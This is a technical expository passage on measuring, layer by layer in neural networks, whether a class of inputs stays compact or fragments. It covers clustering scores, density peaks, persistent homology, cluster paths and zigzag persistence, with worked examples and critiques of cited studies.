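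The silhouette compares each member only with the nearest other class, whereas the GDV averages over all other classes. Adding cats to a comparison set of a hundred kinds of vehicle may sharply lower the silhouette of dogs but hardly change their GDV. Rousseeuw notes that the silhouette suits compact, roughly spherical groups. Joining two distant groups under one label makes a(i) large and lowers the silhouette, but a wide, even spread or a close neighbouring class can lower it too.

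Nearest-class-centre accuracy is the share of representations that lie closer to the mean of their own class than to the mean of any other class. It ranges from 0 to 1, and guessing among C classes of equal size gives 1/C. The accuracy for one class is the same share computed over only that class's members. The class means, like the mean used for centring, should be computed from separate examples.

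Some papers, such as Ben-Shaul and Dekel's *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022), find the class with the nearest mean at each layer and count how often it differs from the network's final answer. On training data that the network classifies perfectly, this mismatch rate is one minus the accuracy of the nearest-mean prediction. On new inputs the two can differ, because the nearest-mean prediction may match the network's answer when both are wrong.

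Accuracy measures whether members fall on the right side of a boundary, not how far they are from it. Once accuracy reaches 100%, a class can contract or spread considerably without changing it. Accuracy can also be low for a class that forms several tight clusters. If two dogs lie at −3, two at 3 and four cats at 0, both class means are 0, so a nearest-mean rule can't tell the classes apart.

A measure based on neighbours handles this case better. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) took the k nearest neighbours of each image at each layer and computed the share from the same class. They chose this measure to avoid assuming that classes form compact clusters. The share ranges from 0 to 1, and averaging it over the members of a class gives the class's score. In the example with the cats, the dogs score 1 when k = 1, because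 each dog's nearest neighbour is another dog. But Dyballa and colleagues set k to the number of examples per class. With k = 4, one of a dog's four neighbours is a dog and three are cats, so the score falls to 0.25. A small k shows whether members of a class have others of the same class nearby, and a large k shows whether the class as a whole stays together. In the six image networks that Dyballa and colleagues tested, the neighbour measure and one based on compact clusters changed in mostly the same way across the layers.

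### Equal spread, different shape

In a layer with a single unit, four dogs could lie at −1, −1, 1 and 1 (the split arrangement) or at −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342 (the even arrangement). In the even arrangement, each dog is 0.894 from the next.

Both groups have a mean of 0. The squared deviations of the split dogs are 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a variance of 1. Those of the evenly spaced dogs are 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, which also gives a variance of 1. Four members form six pairs. Among the split dogs, two pairs are at distance 0 and four at distance 2, so the mean squared distance is (4 × 4)/6 = 2.667. Among the evenly spaced dogs, three pairs are at distance 0.894, two at 1.789 and one at 2.683. The squares of these distances are 0.8, 3.2 and 7.2, so the mean squared distance is (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 3.2 + 7.2)/6 = 2.667. Both results match the formula, since 2n/(n − 1) is 8/3 for four members.

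The other measures need a second class, so let four cars all lie at 5. The table gives the value for the dogs alone.

| Measure | Split dogs | Evenly spaced dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared distance | 2.667 | 2.667 |
| Mean distance | 1.333 | 1.491 |
| Variability ratio | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| GDV | −0.71 | −0.68 |
| Silhouette | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Nearest-class-centre accuracy | 100% | 100% |

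The split dogs look slightly more compact where the two columns differ, but in the opening example they had a larger variance than the evenly spaced ones, 12.5 against 11.25. Intra-class distance measures spread, and neither a high nor a low value can by itself detect a split. The standard deviations in *Intraclass clustering* have the same limitation. A high ratio shows that a unit responds differently to different members of a class, but its responses may vary continuously rather than fall into separate groups.

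The full list of distances contains more information than their average. The split dogs, for example, have only two distances, 0 and 2. Jia and colleagues found that their histograms generally had one peak and inferred that the classes did not consist of many small, distant clusters. This is weak evidence at best, because if a class consists of ten equal groups, only about one pair in ten lies within a group, and the bump these pairs make on the left of the histogram may be hard to see.

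### When the other classes move

Measures that depend on the other classes can also change when the class of interest does not. Suppose the next layer leaves the split dogs at −1, −1, 1 and 1 but moves the cars from 5 to 3. The dogs' variability ratio rises from 0.08 to 0.22, their GDV rises from −0.71 to −0.50, and their silhouette drops from 0.72 to 0.50. On a depth profile, each of these changes would look as if the dogs were spreading apart. Only the nearest-class-centre accuracy stays the same, at 100%.

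Conversely, a class seems to contract when the other classes move away from it. *Stacking-Based Deep Neural Network* (2018) analyses a design called the deep analytic network and shows theoretically that, under certain assumptions and with a small prediction error, the expected intra-class distance changes negligibly from one layer to the next compared with the inter-class distance. Nearly all the improvement in a ratio of the two would then come from the classes moving apart.

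The remedy is to plot both parts. Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman (1989) proposed this for silhouettes in *Some silhouette-based graphics for clustering interpretation*, using a two-dimensional graph of each object's tightness and separation. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* plots the smallest distance between any two class means during training alongside within-class variation.

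Both parts, however, still depend on the scale of the activations, so comparing them across layers requires a common unit. This can be the variance of a large set of inputs at the same layer, which should include many kinds of picture so that no single class has much influence on it. Suppose the variance of the dogs stays at 0.1 of this reference while the squared distance between the dog and cat centres falls from 0.5 to 0.2 of it. The ratio of the variance to the squared distance then rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because the centres have moved closer. The ratio would rise by the same amount if the squared distance stayed at 0.5 and the variance grew to 0.25 because the dogs had spread out.

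## Measuring whether a class has split into groups

An average distance cannot show whether a class has split, so we need to look for the groups directly. Joint clustering sorts the representations of all inputs (dogs, cats and cars) at one layer into clusters, then counts the dogs in each cluster. Within-class clustering looks for groups among the dogs alone.

### Clustering all inputs or only the class

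Joint clustering shows whether the dogs stay together when everything else is clustered with them, while within-class clustering uses only the dogs and shows whether there is a gap among them. The two can disagree in either direction. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, illustrates this. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm searches for the k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre.

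Suppose a layer with a single unit puts four dogs at 0, 1, 7 and 8 and four cars at 50. With k = 2, k-means puts all the dogs in one cluster and all the cars in the other, so the class looks intact even though the dogs form two pairs. Now suppose the dogs are at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and two cats are at 10 and 11. Separating dogs from cats gives a total squared distance to the cluster means of 45.5. Putting the dogs at 0 and 3 in one cluster and everything else in the other gives only 18.5, so k-means splits the dogs even though they are evenly spaced.

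If joint clustering divides a class, it is worth clustering that class alone before concluding that it has split. But joint clustering lets us compare gaps within a class to gaps between classes. A gap between indoor and outdoor dogs means more if it is as wide as the gap between dogs and cats.

### Three scores for fragmentation

Joint clustering gives a list of shares. Let pₖ be the share of the class's members that fall in cluster k. Three scores summarise the list:

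- largest-share fragmentation: 1 − max pₖ
- entropy, in bits: H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where empty clusters add nothing
- effective number of groups: 2^H

The effective number is the number of equal-sized groups that would have the same entropy. If 90 of 100 dogs are in one cluster and 10 in another, the largest-share fragmentation is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the effective number is 2^0.469 = 1.38 groups.

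| How 100 members divide | Largest-share fragmentation | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.1 | 0.469 | 1.38 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.4 | 0.971 | 1.96 |
| 60 / 10 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.4 | 1.771 | 3.41 |

The largest-share score is the easiest to interpret because it is the fraction of members outside the main cluster. But it doesn't depend on how those members are arranged, so the last two rows get the same value.

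Entropy counts every cluster, including those too small to matter. Wiredu-Aidoo (2026), in *The Mass Agreement Score*, tested how much difference this makes with 10,000 points in clusters of 4950, 4950 and 100. Breaking the smallest cluster into 100 single points raised the entropy-based effective number of clusters from 2.10 to 2.20, while an alternative effective number, 1/Σpₖ², stayed at 2.04. Cutting one of the large clusters in half raised the two numbers to 2.96 and 2.72. Both respond mainly to large groups, so the choice between them matters only if a clustering produces many fragments.

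Dividing the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of clusters, gives a score between 0 and 1. In the same test, this score fell from 0.68 to 0.17 when the smallest cluster broke up, even though 99% of the points hadn't moved. The undivided entropy is safer if the number of clusters varies from layer to layer. Wiredu-Aidoo's own score avoids this problem, but it can't replace a measure of fragmentation. It measures how evenly sized the clusters are, so two equal clusters and four equal clusters both score 1.

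All three scores take their lowest values (0, 0 bits and 1 group) if the algorithm puts every input into one cluster. They therefore need to be paired with a measure such as purity, the share of inputs whose label matches the majority label of their cluster.

### Choosing the number of clusters

For joint clustering, the number of classes is a natural starting value for k. With k clusters, largest-share fragmentation can't exceed 1 − 1/k and the effective number can't exceed k, so a small k may hide a split. A large k splits even compact classes. It is best to try a range of values and check whether the conclusion changes.

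*LUQ* (2025) applies k-means to each layer of a multimodal language model and uses the entropy of the cluster shares to decide which layers to store at lower precision. To choose k, it ranks the layers by entropy for increasing values of k and measures how much each ranking differs from the previous one. The same check works for a single class. If the dogs are more fragmented at layer 8 than at layer 12 with 10 clusters, they should still be more fragmented at layer 8 with 15 and 20.

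There is no obvious number of clusters to start with when clustering within a class, so a common approach is to try several and compare quality scores. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calculates three such scores at each layer. The first is the silhouette introduced above, applied to clusters instead of classes. The second, the Caliński-Harabasz index, divides the variance between clusters by the variance within them and corrects for the number of clusters, so higher values are better. The third, the Davies-Bouldin index, pairs each cluster with its most similar neighbour, divides the sum of the two clusters' spreads by the distance between their centres, and averages the results, so lower values are better.

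These scores need at least two clusters, so they cannot show that a class is a single group. For the dogs at 0, 1, 7 and 8, the average silhouette is 0.86 with two clusters and 0.42 with three. For the evenly spaced dogs at 0, 3, 6 and 9, it is 0.47 with two and 0.13 with three. Choosing the highest silhouette gives two clusters in both cases, although only the first class has split. Whether 0.47 indicates a real gap depends on the null baseline, which is the score that data without groups would produce.

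### Density peaks

Density-based clustering finds dense regions of points separated by sparse ones. This is close to the definition of a split, which requires few members between the groups. The method does not need a preset number of clusters and can return a single group.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used a method called Advanced Density Peaks. It estimates the density around each point i from its k nearest neighbours, with k = 16 in their study:

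ρᵢ = k/(N · Vᵢ).

N is the number of points, and Vᵢ is the volume of a ball around point i that just reaches its sixteenth-nearest neighbour. Here k is the number of neighbours, not clusters. Volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power of the dimension. If the dimension were the number of units, which runs into the thousands, tiny differences in distance would become enormous differences in density. The method therefore first estimates how many dimensions the data occupy near each point. For Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, this estimate peaked at 14 when the prompt contained only the question.

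The method next finds the peaks, which are points denser than all those around them, and assigns every other point to a peak. The densest point on the border between two neighbouring clusters is called a saddle. If a peak is not clearly denser than the saddle in a statistical test, the method merges the two clusters, and it repeats this until every remaining peak passes. A large, evenly spread class has no dip in density, so it should come out as one group. A saddle with a tenth of the peak's density marks a much clearer split than one with half the peak's density.

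The method is least reliable for small subgroups. If a subgroup has 16 members or fewer, each member's sixteenth-nearest neighbour lies outside it, so the estimated density is too low and the subgroup's peak may disappear.

Doimo and colleagues applied the method jointly to 9181 exam questions from 57 subjects. When each prompt began with five solved examples, layer 4 of Llama 3 8B had 77 clusters, and 75 of them drew more than 80% of their points from a single subject. Since there are only 57 subjects, some must have split across several clusters, even though the clusters were nearly pure.

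Studies that use density peaks often measure how well clusters match labels with the adjusted Rand index. It is based on how many pairs of inputs are either together in both the clusters and the labels or apart in both. After a correction for chance, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than random. Doimo and colleagues report a maximum of 0.82 for Llama 3 8B. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* uses the index to compare density peaks with 300 image classes, and *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) uses it on text embeddings from language models. The index falls both when classes split and when they mix, and it gives one score for all classes, so cluster shares are still needed to see what happened to a single class, such as dogs.

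### Connected components

Another approach links each pair of class members within a distance ε of each other and counts the connected pieces, or components. As ε increases from a very small value, the count falls from one component per member to one for the whole class. How it falls between these extremes is evidence of whether the class has split into groups.

With dogs at 0, 1, 7 and 8, there are four components while ε is below 1, two from 1 up to 6, and one from 6 onwards. With dogs at 0, 3, 6 and 9, there are four components below 3 and one from then on. Only the split class ever has two components, and it has them over a long interval. Tracking a shape over all thresholds is called persistent homology, and the length of such an interval is called its persistence. Counting components is the zero-dimensional case, and higher dimensions count loops and hollow spaces.

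A few stray points can change the number of components. If a fifth dog joins the split class at 4, there are three components for thresholds from 1 up to 3 and then only one, so no threshold gives two. An outlier far from all the others adds a component, because it stays separate just as a large group would. Recording the size of each component and ignoring very small ones helps. The threshold has the units of the layer's distances, so the ratio between the two ends of an interval (6 in the example) is easier to compare across layers than the difference.

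Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, applied these ideas layer by layer. In one experiment, one class consisted of nine separate disks in the plane, and the other filled the space around them. They trained at least 30 networks of each design to tell the two apart. In ten-layer networks, the number of components in the nine-disk class dropped steeply with depth. The drop was fastest with ReLU, an operation that sets negative activations to zero. The number fell more slowly with the smooth tanh function and occasionally rose from one layer to the next.

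To compare layers, Naitzat and colleagues linked each point to its 14 nearest neighbours and measured distance by the number of links on the shortest route. Multiplying all activations by ten does not change this distance. The width of a gap hardly matters either, because two groups count as separate whenever no member of one is among the 14 nearest neighbours of a member of the other. They chose 14 because it gave the correct number of groups, nine, for the original disks, but the choice can't be checked this way for photographs of dogs, where nobody knows the correct number in advance.

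Their test on handwritten zeros shows how much the threshold matters. The table below gives the total number of components, loops and hollow spaces in a ReLU network. (The study does not list the components separately for this test.)

| Threshold | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layers 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 106 | 27 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
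| 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the lowest threshold, the class seems to merge into one group over six layers, while at the highest it is one group from the start. A count of groups at a single threshold is therefore hard to interpret.

Later work also suggests that the falling counts may overstate how quickly a network joins the parts of a class. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the rapid drop on smaller samples of the artificial data, but finds a much more gradual change when it calculates which parts the network has actually joined. Early layers may bend a class so that its parts are close enough to be counted as one while they are still separate. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, notes that narrow layers appeared to reduce the counts faster than wide ones,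 so differences in width could affect comparisons between networks.

### HOLE

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) build a tool that uses component counts to inspect trained networks. They acknowledge that the components are the same as the clusters found by single-linkage clustering, an established method that repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. HOLE adds several linked diagrams and a way to choose the threshold.

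HOLE clusters inputs from all classes together. In the main experiments, Athreya and Rosen ran 20 photographs from each of ten classes through a twelve-layer vision transformer and calculated the cosine distance between every pair at each layer. As the threshold rises, HOLE computes purity, P, and homogeneity, H, the fraction of inputs that lie in the largest cluster of their own class. (Elsewhere, "homogeneity" usually means something closer to purity.) When classes are the same size, 1 − H is the average largest-share fragmentation. HOLE then selects the threshold that maximizes 0.7P + 0.3H.

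| Layer | Components | Purity | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 197 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The selection rule exaggerates how sharply the classes appear to come together at layer 9. If every photograph is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, which gives a score of 0.715. A threshold with 80% purity scores higher only if its homogeneity exceeds 0.52. When no threshold separates the classes well, the rule therefore picks one that leaves each photograph in its own cluster. The homogeneity of 0.05 in the early layers means that HOLE found no clusters matching the classes, not that each class had split into twenty groups.

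Athreya and Rosen repeated the analysis with ten random samples of 200 photographs. The last layer had between 18 and 52 components, but after they removed the smallest, 9 or 10 remained every time. The number of large components is evidently much more stable than the total. The total also rose from 23 with 250 photographs to 464 with 2000, so raw counts from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

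In another test, Athreya and Rosen added visual noise to the photographs. With the strongest noise, the network's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 68.3%, the number of components in the last layer rose from 33 to 128, and the average largest share fell from 0.87 to 0.37. Purity stayed at about 0.95. They conclude that each class breaks into several small clusters instead of mixing with other classes.

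The classes seem to have spread out and lost members at the edges rather than split into groups. A largest share of 0.37 means that about 74 of the 200 photographs were in the main clusters of their classes. If there were ten main clusters, the other 126 photographs made up the remaining 118 components, so at least 110 of these components were single photographs.

Athreya and Rosen also stored the network's weights at lower precision, as developers do to save memory. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 in layer 11. They argue that this reveals damage that barely shows in accuracy. However, in their separate analysis, also averaged over three samples, the unmodified network scored 0.77 and 0.87 in the same two layers. The two measurements of the unmodified network differ by 0.06 and 0.02, which makes the drops of 0.10 and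 0.05 less convincing.

A rare class can also look more fragmented simply because it has fewer members in the sample. When classes were sampled unevenly, those with at least 15 photographs had an average largest share of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for those with five or fewer.

### Counting decision regions

*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2024) measures how a network's predictions vary between images of the same class. Mouton and colleagues take the representations of three such training images at one layer, and place 2500 evenly spaced points around them on the plane through all three. They pass each point through the remaining layers and record the predicted class. Neighbouring points with the same prediction form a region, and the fragmentation is the number of regions, averaged over 500 such triplets. Sonthalia and colleagues, who count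 failed transfers of a concept direction, also use "fragmentation" for something other than grouping.

In their image classifiers, the number of regions was highest when the network was just large enough to fit its training data. The number decreased with depth, and a reader could easily mistake this decrease for a sign that a class is coming together.

However, each count uses only three members of the class, and almost none of the 2500 points correspond to an actual image. The procedure measures the decision function, the rule the later layers use to assign a class to every position in the space. If the network predicts "dog" everywhere between the indoor dogs and the outdoor dogs, a plane through three dogs has one region, even if the two groups are far apart with no images between them. A tight group of dogs can produce several regions if the predictions around it change over short distances.

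### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does most of the class stay in one cluster when other classes are present? | Joint clustering, largest-share fragmentation and purity |
| Over how many clusters does the class spread? | Joint clustering, effective number of groups |
| Is there a dip in density within the class? | Within-class clustering with density peaks |
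| Is there an empty gap within the class, and how wide is it? | Within-class component counts over all thresholds, with component sizes |
| Do the clusters match the labels overall? | Adjusted Rand index |
| Does the predicted class change between members? | Decision regions on a plane through three members |

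## Following the groups from one layer to the next

Suppose a clustering algorithm divides 80 dog photographs into two clusters of 40 at each of three layers. At every layer, the largest-share fragmentation is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. Both scores are the same whether the same 40 photographs stay together throughout or each layer divides the dogs differently. In the second case, the first layer might separate indoor from outdoor dogs, the second long-haired from short-haired dogs, and the third close-ups from distant shots. Telling the two cases apart requires tracking which photographs are clustered together at each layer.

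### Paths and path entropy

A path is the sequence of clusters to which one input belongs, such as A → C → E. If the same dogs stay together, there are two paths with 40 dogs on each. If each layer divides the dogs independently, all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations occur, with 10 dogs on each when the numbers balance exactly. Path entropy applies the entropy formula to paths instead of clusters:

H(path) = −Σ q_γ log₂ q_γ,

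where q_γ is the share of the class on path γ. Two paths of 40 give 1 bit, and eight paths of 10 give 3 bits. The effective number of paths, 2^H, is 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. These are the two extremes, because path entropy can't be lower than the highest single-layer entropy or higher than the sum of the single-layer entropies.

Long paths need many examples. With two clusters at each of twelve layers, there are 4096 possible paths, but 80 dogs can follow at most 80 of them. If the dogs were regrouped independently at each layer, the result would therefore be about log₂ 80 = 6.3 bits instead of 12. Using a few well-spaced layers or comparing two layers at a time reduces this problem.

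Comparing only neighbouring layers can miss a grouping that disappears and returns. Suppose the first and third layers separate indoor from outdoor dogs, while the second separates long-haired from short-haired ones. The dogs then follow four paths of 20, which gives 2 bits. But comparing layer 1 with layer 2, and layer 2 with layer 3, gives the same results as independent regrouping. We can see that the original groups came back only by following the whole path or comparing layers 1 and 3 directly.

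### Matching clusters by the members they share

Clustering algorithms number their clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 0 at one layer has no particular connection with cluster 0 at the next. Two clusters are connected by the members they share. A table of transitions counts the shared members for each pair of an earlier and a later cluster. In the examples below, A and B are the clusters at one layer, and C and D are those at the next.

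| Change | A → C | A → D | B → C | B → D | Forward entropy (bits) | Backward entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups persist | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B merge | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A splits | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Members regroup | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| A few members move | 36 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Forward entropy is the uncertainty about a dog's next cluster when its current one is known. It equals the path entropy over the two layers minus the entropy of the first layer. Backward entropy is the uncertainty about the dog's current cluster when its next one is known, and equals the path entropy minus the entropy of the second layer. A split raises only the forward entropy, a merge raises only the backward entropy, and regrouping raises both. The adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings is less informative because it is about 0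 for both a complete merge and independent regrouping.

One can decide which clusters match by dividing the number of members two clusters share by the number that belong to at least one of them. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for A and C when the groups persist, 36/44 = 0.82 when a few members move, and 20/60 = 0.33 when the members regroup.

The index needs a baseline when clusters differ in size. If each layer has one cluster of 72 dogs and another of 8, the large clusters at two layers will share about 65 dogs even if the clusterings are unrelated. Their Jaccard index is again about 0.82, although no grouping has carried over. Shuffling the cluster assignments at one layer and recomputing the index gives the value expected by chance.

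The clustering algorithm also limits which changes can appear. K-means with k = 2, applied to the dogs alone, splits them into two clusters even after the groups have merged, so the table may show regrouping instead of a merge. Joint clustering can show the merge, because all the dogs can move into one cluster while other classes occupy the other clusters.

Stable paths do not prove that a gap exists, either. If four dogs have activations of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the next layer doubles them, k-means splits the dogs the same way at both layers, giving two stable paths through an evenly spread class. Such stability is likely in residual networks and transformers because each block adds its output to its input, so neighbouring layers tend to be similar.

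Some methods connect concepts across layers instead of following the members of a class. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) searches for concepts at each layer of an image model without labels and assigns weights to the connections between them. *ConceptFlow* (2025) associates each filter of a convolutional network with a set of concepts and traces how these pass between filters. Such connections may help explain a merge or a split, but a table of transitions is the direct way to check whether the same 40 dogs stay together.

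### The cluster-path method

*Cluster Paths*, the source of the formal portraits mentioned earlier, develops the idea into a full procedure:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and record the activations at several layers, leaving out the input and the early convolutional layers.
2. Cluster each layer separately with k-means, using images from all classes and ten random starts, and store the cluster centres.
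3. For any image, find the nearest centre at each layer.
4. Write down the cluster numbers in order, for example 2 → 5 → 1.

Four metrics accompany the method:

- Path complexity is the number of possible paths, K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L, where K_l is the number of clusters at layer l.
- Weighted path purity is purity calculated for paths instead of clusters.
- Decision-alignment faithfulness is the share of images for which a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, correctly predicts the network's answer from the path alone.
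- Path agreement is the average share of layers at which an image stays in the same cluster after a small change, such as added noise.

The researchers increase the number of clusters until faithfulness stops improving much, and use the smallest number that reaches this level. They do not measure how a single class divides among the paths. If 80 dogs followed 80 different paths, the purity would still be 1. Path entropy, calculated for one class at a time, measures this division.

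#### Cats and dogs with coloured patches

One experiment used the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers added a red patch to cats and a blue patch to dogs in 90% of the images, then trained a small network to tell the animals apart. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same patches. When the researchers randomised the patch colours, accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing.

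They then clustered 10,000 images at four layers, with two clusters at each of the first three layers and three clusters at the last. Almost all the images followed one of three paths through these clusters.

| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 52 | 4526 | Almost all blue |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

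About 91% of the cats follow the red path and 8% the mixed one. Their path entropy is 0.50 bits, equivalent to 1.41 equally common paths. The 52 cats on the blue path are grouped with the dogs that have the same patch colour.

In the table, the 5419 images in cluster 0 at the third layer split into groups of 4572 and 847 at the last layer. The images with mixed colours may already have been separate at the earlier layers, where having only two clusters forced them into either the red or the blue group. Using three clusters at those layers would test this.

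Purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when the researchers randomised the colours. The groups may have stayed together, since images can still be grouped by colour when colour no longer predicts the animal. A check without clusters supports this reading, as more than 90% of the training images nearest to a red-patched image in the randomised data also had a red patch, at every layer tested. The fall in accuracy is still the strongest evidence that the network used the colour, since it came from changing the images rather than from clustering them.

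#### Hair colour

The second network classified portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair, with 87% accuracy on test images. Five clusters at each of four layers give 625 possible paths, and the 40 most common covered 93% of the predictions.

Two blond paths, 4 → 0 → 0 → 2 and 3 → 0 → 0 → 2, differ only at the first clustered layer. One contains mostly darker blond women against warm, earthy backgrounds, and the other contains platinum-blond portraits against black or white. In a table of transitions, this appears as a merge. However, each later layer has only five clusters for all the portraits, so checking whether the gap between the two groups had closed would require clustering within the class.

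The clusters at the last layer alone had a faithfulness score of 71%, meaning they predicted 71% of the network's answers, and the full path scored 81%. The last layer consists of five scores, one per hair type, and the highest score is the answer. A perfect description of that layer would predict every answer, so the missing 29% reflects information that k-means discarded. The earlier clusters recover some of it, and the researchers conclude that the intermediate layers add significant context. But finer clusters at the last layer also recover some of it, raising faithfulness to 88% with ten clusters and about 90% with fifteen. None of these scores shows that the network uses the clusters.

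Path agreement stayed at 97% or more under light noise and fell to 90% under stronger noise, when accuracy was 93%. The abstract gives 96% without a noise level. Path agreement is a percentage of cluster assignments, whereas accuracy is a percentage of images. If 10% of the cluster assignments change over four layers, from 10% to 40% of the images have a new path.

Small shifts had a larger effect. Moving portraits by up to 5% of their width and height reduced path agreement to 81% and accuracy to 91%. Accuracy here evidently means agreement with the network's original answers, because it starts at 100%. Part of the drop in path agreement may come from the first clustered layer, which contains all 4096 convolutional activations without averaging over positions and is therefore sensitive to where the face is. An image near a cluster boundary can also switch clusters after a very small movement.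 A fall in path agreement is therefore a reason to look at the distances, but it doesn't prove that the network has reorganised the class.

#### A vision transformer

To test the method at a larger scale, the researchers applied it to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which has 1000 classes. They used 20 clusters at each of three blocks and 100 at the final classification layer. Of the 800,000 possible paths, 28,712 occurred. The 100 most common covered 17% of the images and the 1000 most common covered 47%.

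Only 3.6% of the possible paths are used, which the researchers take as a sign that representations concentrate on a few routes. But the number of used paths cannot exceed the number of images, so this share depends on how many images are sampled. Comparing it with the share after shuffling the clusters at each layer would show how much of the concentration is real. The final layer also averages only one cluster for every ten classes, too few to follow a single breed of dog.

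A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then named the differences between paths that diverge at one layer. Its labels included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones" at the first block, and clear and cloudy skies at a later one. Its instructions were to name the visual feature that best distinguished each group, so it would probably have given a label even for an arbitrary division of a continuous range of colours. The labels are best treated as guesses to test on new images.

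Rare paths can reveal unusual or mislabelled members of a class. One rare blond path contained eight portraits, and the network's prediction disagreed with the label for four of them. The researchers also used rare paths to detect images unlike the training data. The average score was 0.97 for each of three image collections, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For this test, they replaced k-means on the activations with a statistical model of six summary values per layer, such as the mean and maximum, so the result provides little evidence about the paths described above.

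### Following words through language models

Smigaj's Concept Trajectory Analysis (June 2025) applies the idea of paths to a language model. Smigaj followed 1,228 words through GPT-2 and concluded that the model groups them by grammar more than by meaning. The work is independent and, as far as is known, not peer reviewed.

Such a comparison depends on how finely each set of labels divides the words. Large random clusters would have a purity of about 0.25 for four equally common grammatical classes and about 0.025 for forty equally common topics. A fair test therefore needs to correct for chance and, ideally, use similar numbers of grammatical classes and topics. Word frequency could also explain the result, because it affects representations and may differ between grammatical classes. Many English words, such as "run", can be either nouns or verbs, so their grammatical label is uncertain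 without a sentence.

If the subgroups are already known, one can follow the distance between them across layers without clustering. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) placed 15 ambiguous words, such as "bank", in pairs of sentences that called for different meanings. In three small language models, the distance between the representations of the two uses grew by a factor of up to 5.6 by the final layer. Unambiguous words did not show this effect, so a general growth in distances is unlikely to explain it. However, each representation was an average over the whole prompt, so some of the separation may come from the surrounding words.

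Pandey and colleagues also tracked categories such as animals and vehicles with a convergence index, the mean distance to other categories minus the mean distance within the category. They report that all their effects vanish when they shuffle the order of the layers. Shuffling the layers does not change any distance within a layer, so for this index the control can only test the order of its values. They also shuffled the category labels, which is the more relevant control for whether the members belong together. The index is in the units of each layer's activations, so a rise may partly reflect a change of scale.

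### Zigzag persistence

Zigzag persistence can follow connected groups through the layers without a preset number of clusters. Ordinary persistent homology, described above, varies the distance threshold within one layer, whereas zigzag persistence keeps the rule for linking points fixed and moves from layer to layer. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, ICML 2025) applied it to the representations of prompts.

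At each layer, the method links every point to its k nearest neighbours. Between each pair of successive layers, it inserts an intermediate graph containing only the links present in both. Moving from a layer to the intermediate graph removes links, and moving to the next layer adds them, hence the name zigzag. The method uses the shared links to track a component from one layer to the next. A component is "born" at the layer where it first appears and "dies" where it joins an older one or is no longer separate.

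In the example of the 80 dogs, assume that links connect dogs within each group of 40 but not between the groups. If the same dogs stay together, two components last through all three layers. If the dogs regroup, only one component lasts throughout, while a second appears at each layer and disappears before the next. Each layer has two components in both cases, but their lifetimes differ.

A single member changing groups can greatly alter the lifetimes. The number of components that survive from one layer to the next equals the number of pieces in a graph that combines the links of both layers. If one dog moves from the first group to the second and the other 79 stay, the combined graph links this dog to both its old group and its new one, which joins everything into one piece. The method then records one death and one birth, just as it would if all the dogs had regrouped. The intermediate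 graph still distinguishes the two cases, because it can have as few as three pieces after a single move but has at least four if both old groups divide between both new ones. A table of transitions is a useful supplement because it gives the number of members that moved.

Gardinazzi and colleagues reported results for loops rather than separate groups (components), because each layer had tens of thousands of loops and comparatively few components. They analysed sets of 500 prompts in four language models with 32 layers each. They tried between 1 and 15 neighbours and chose four, which gave the most features overall.

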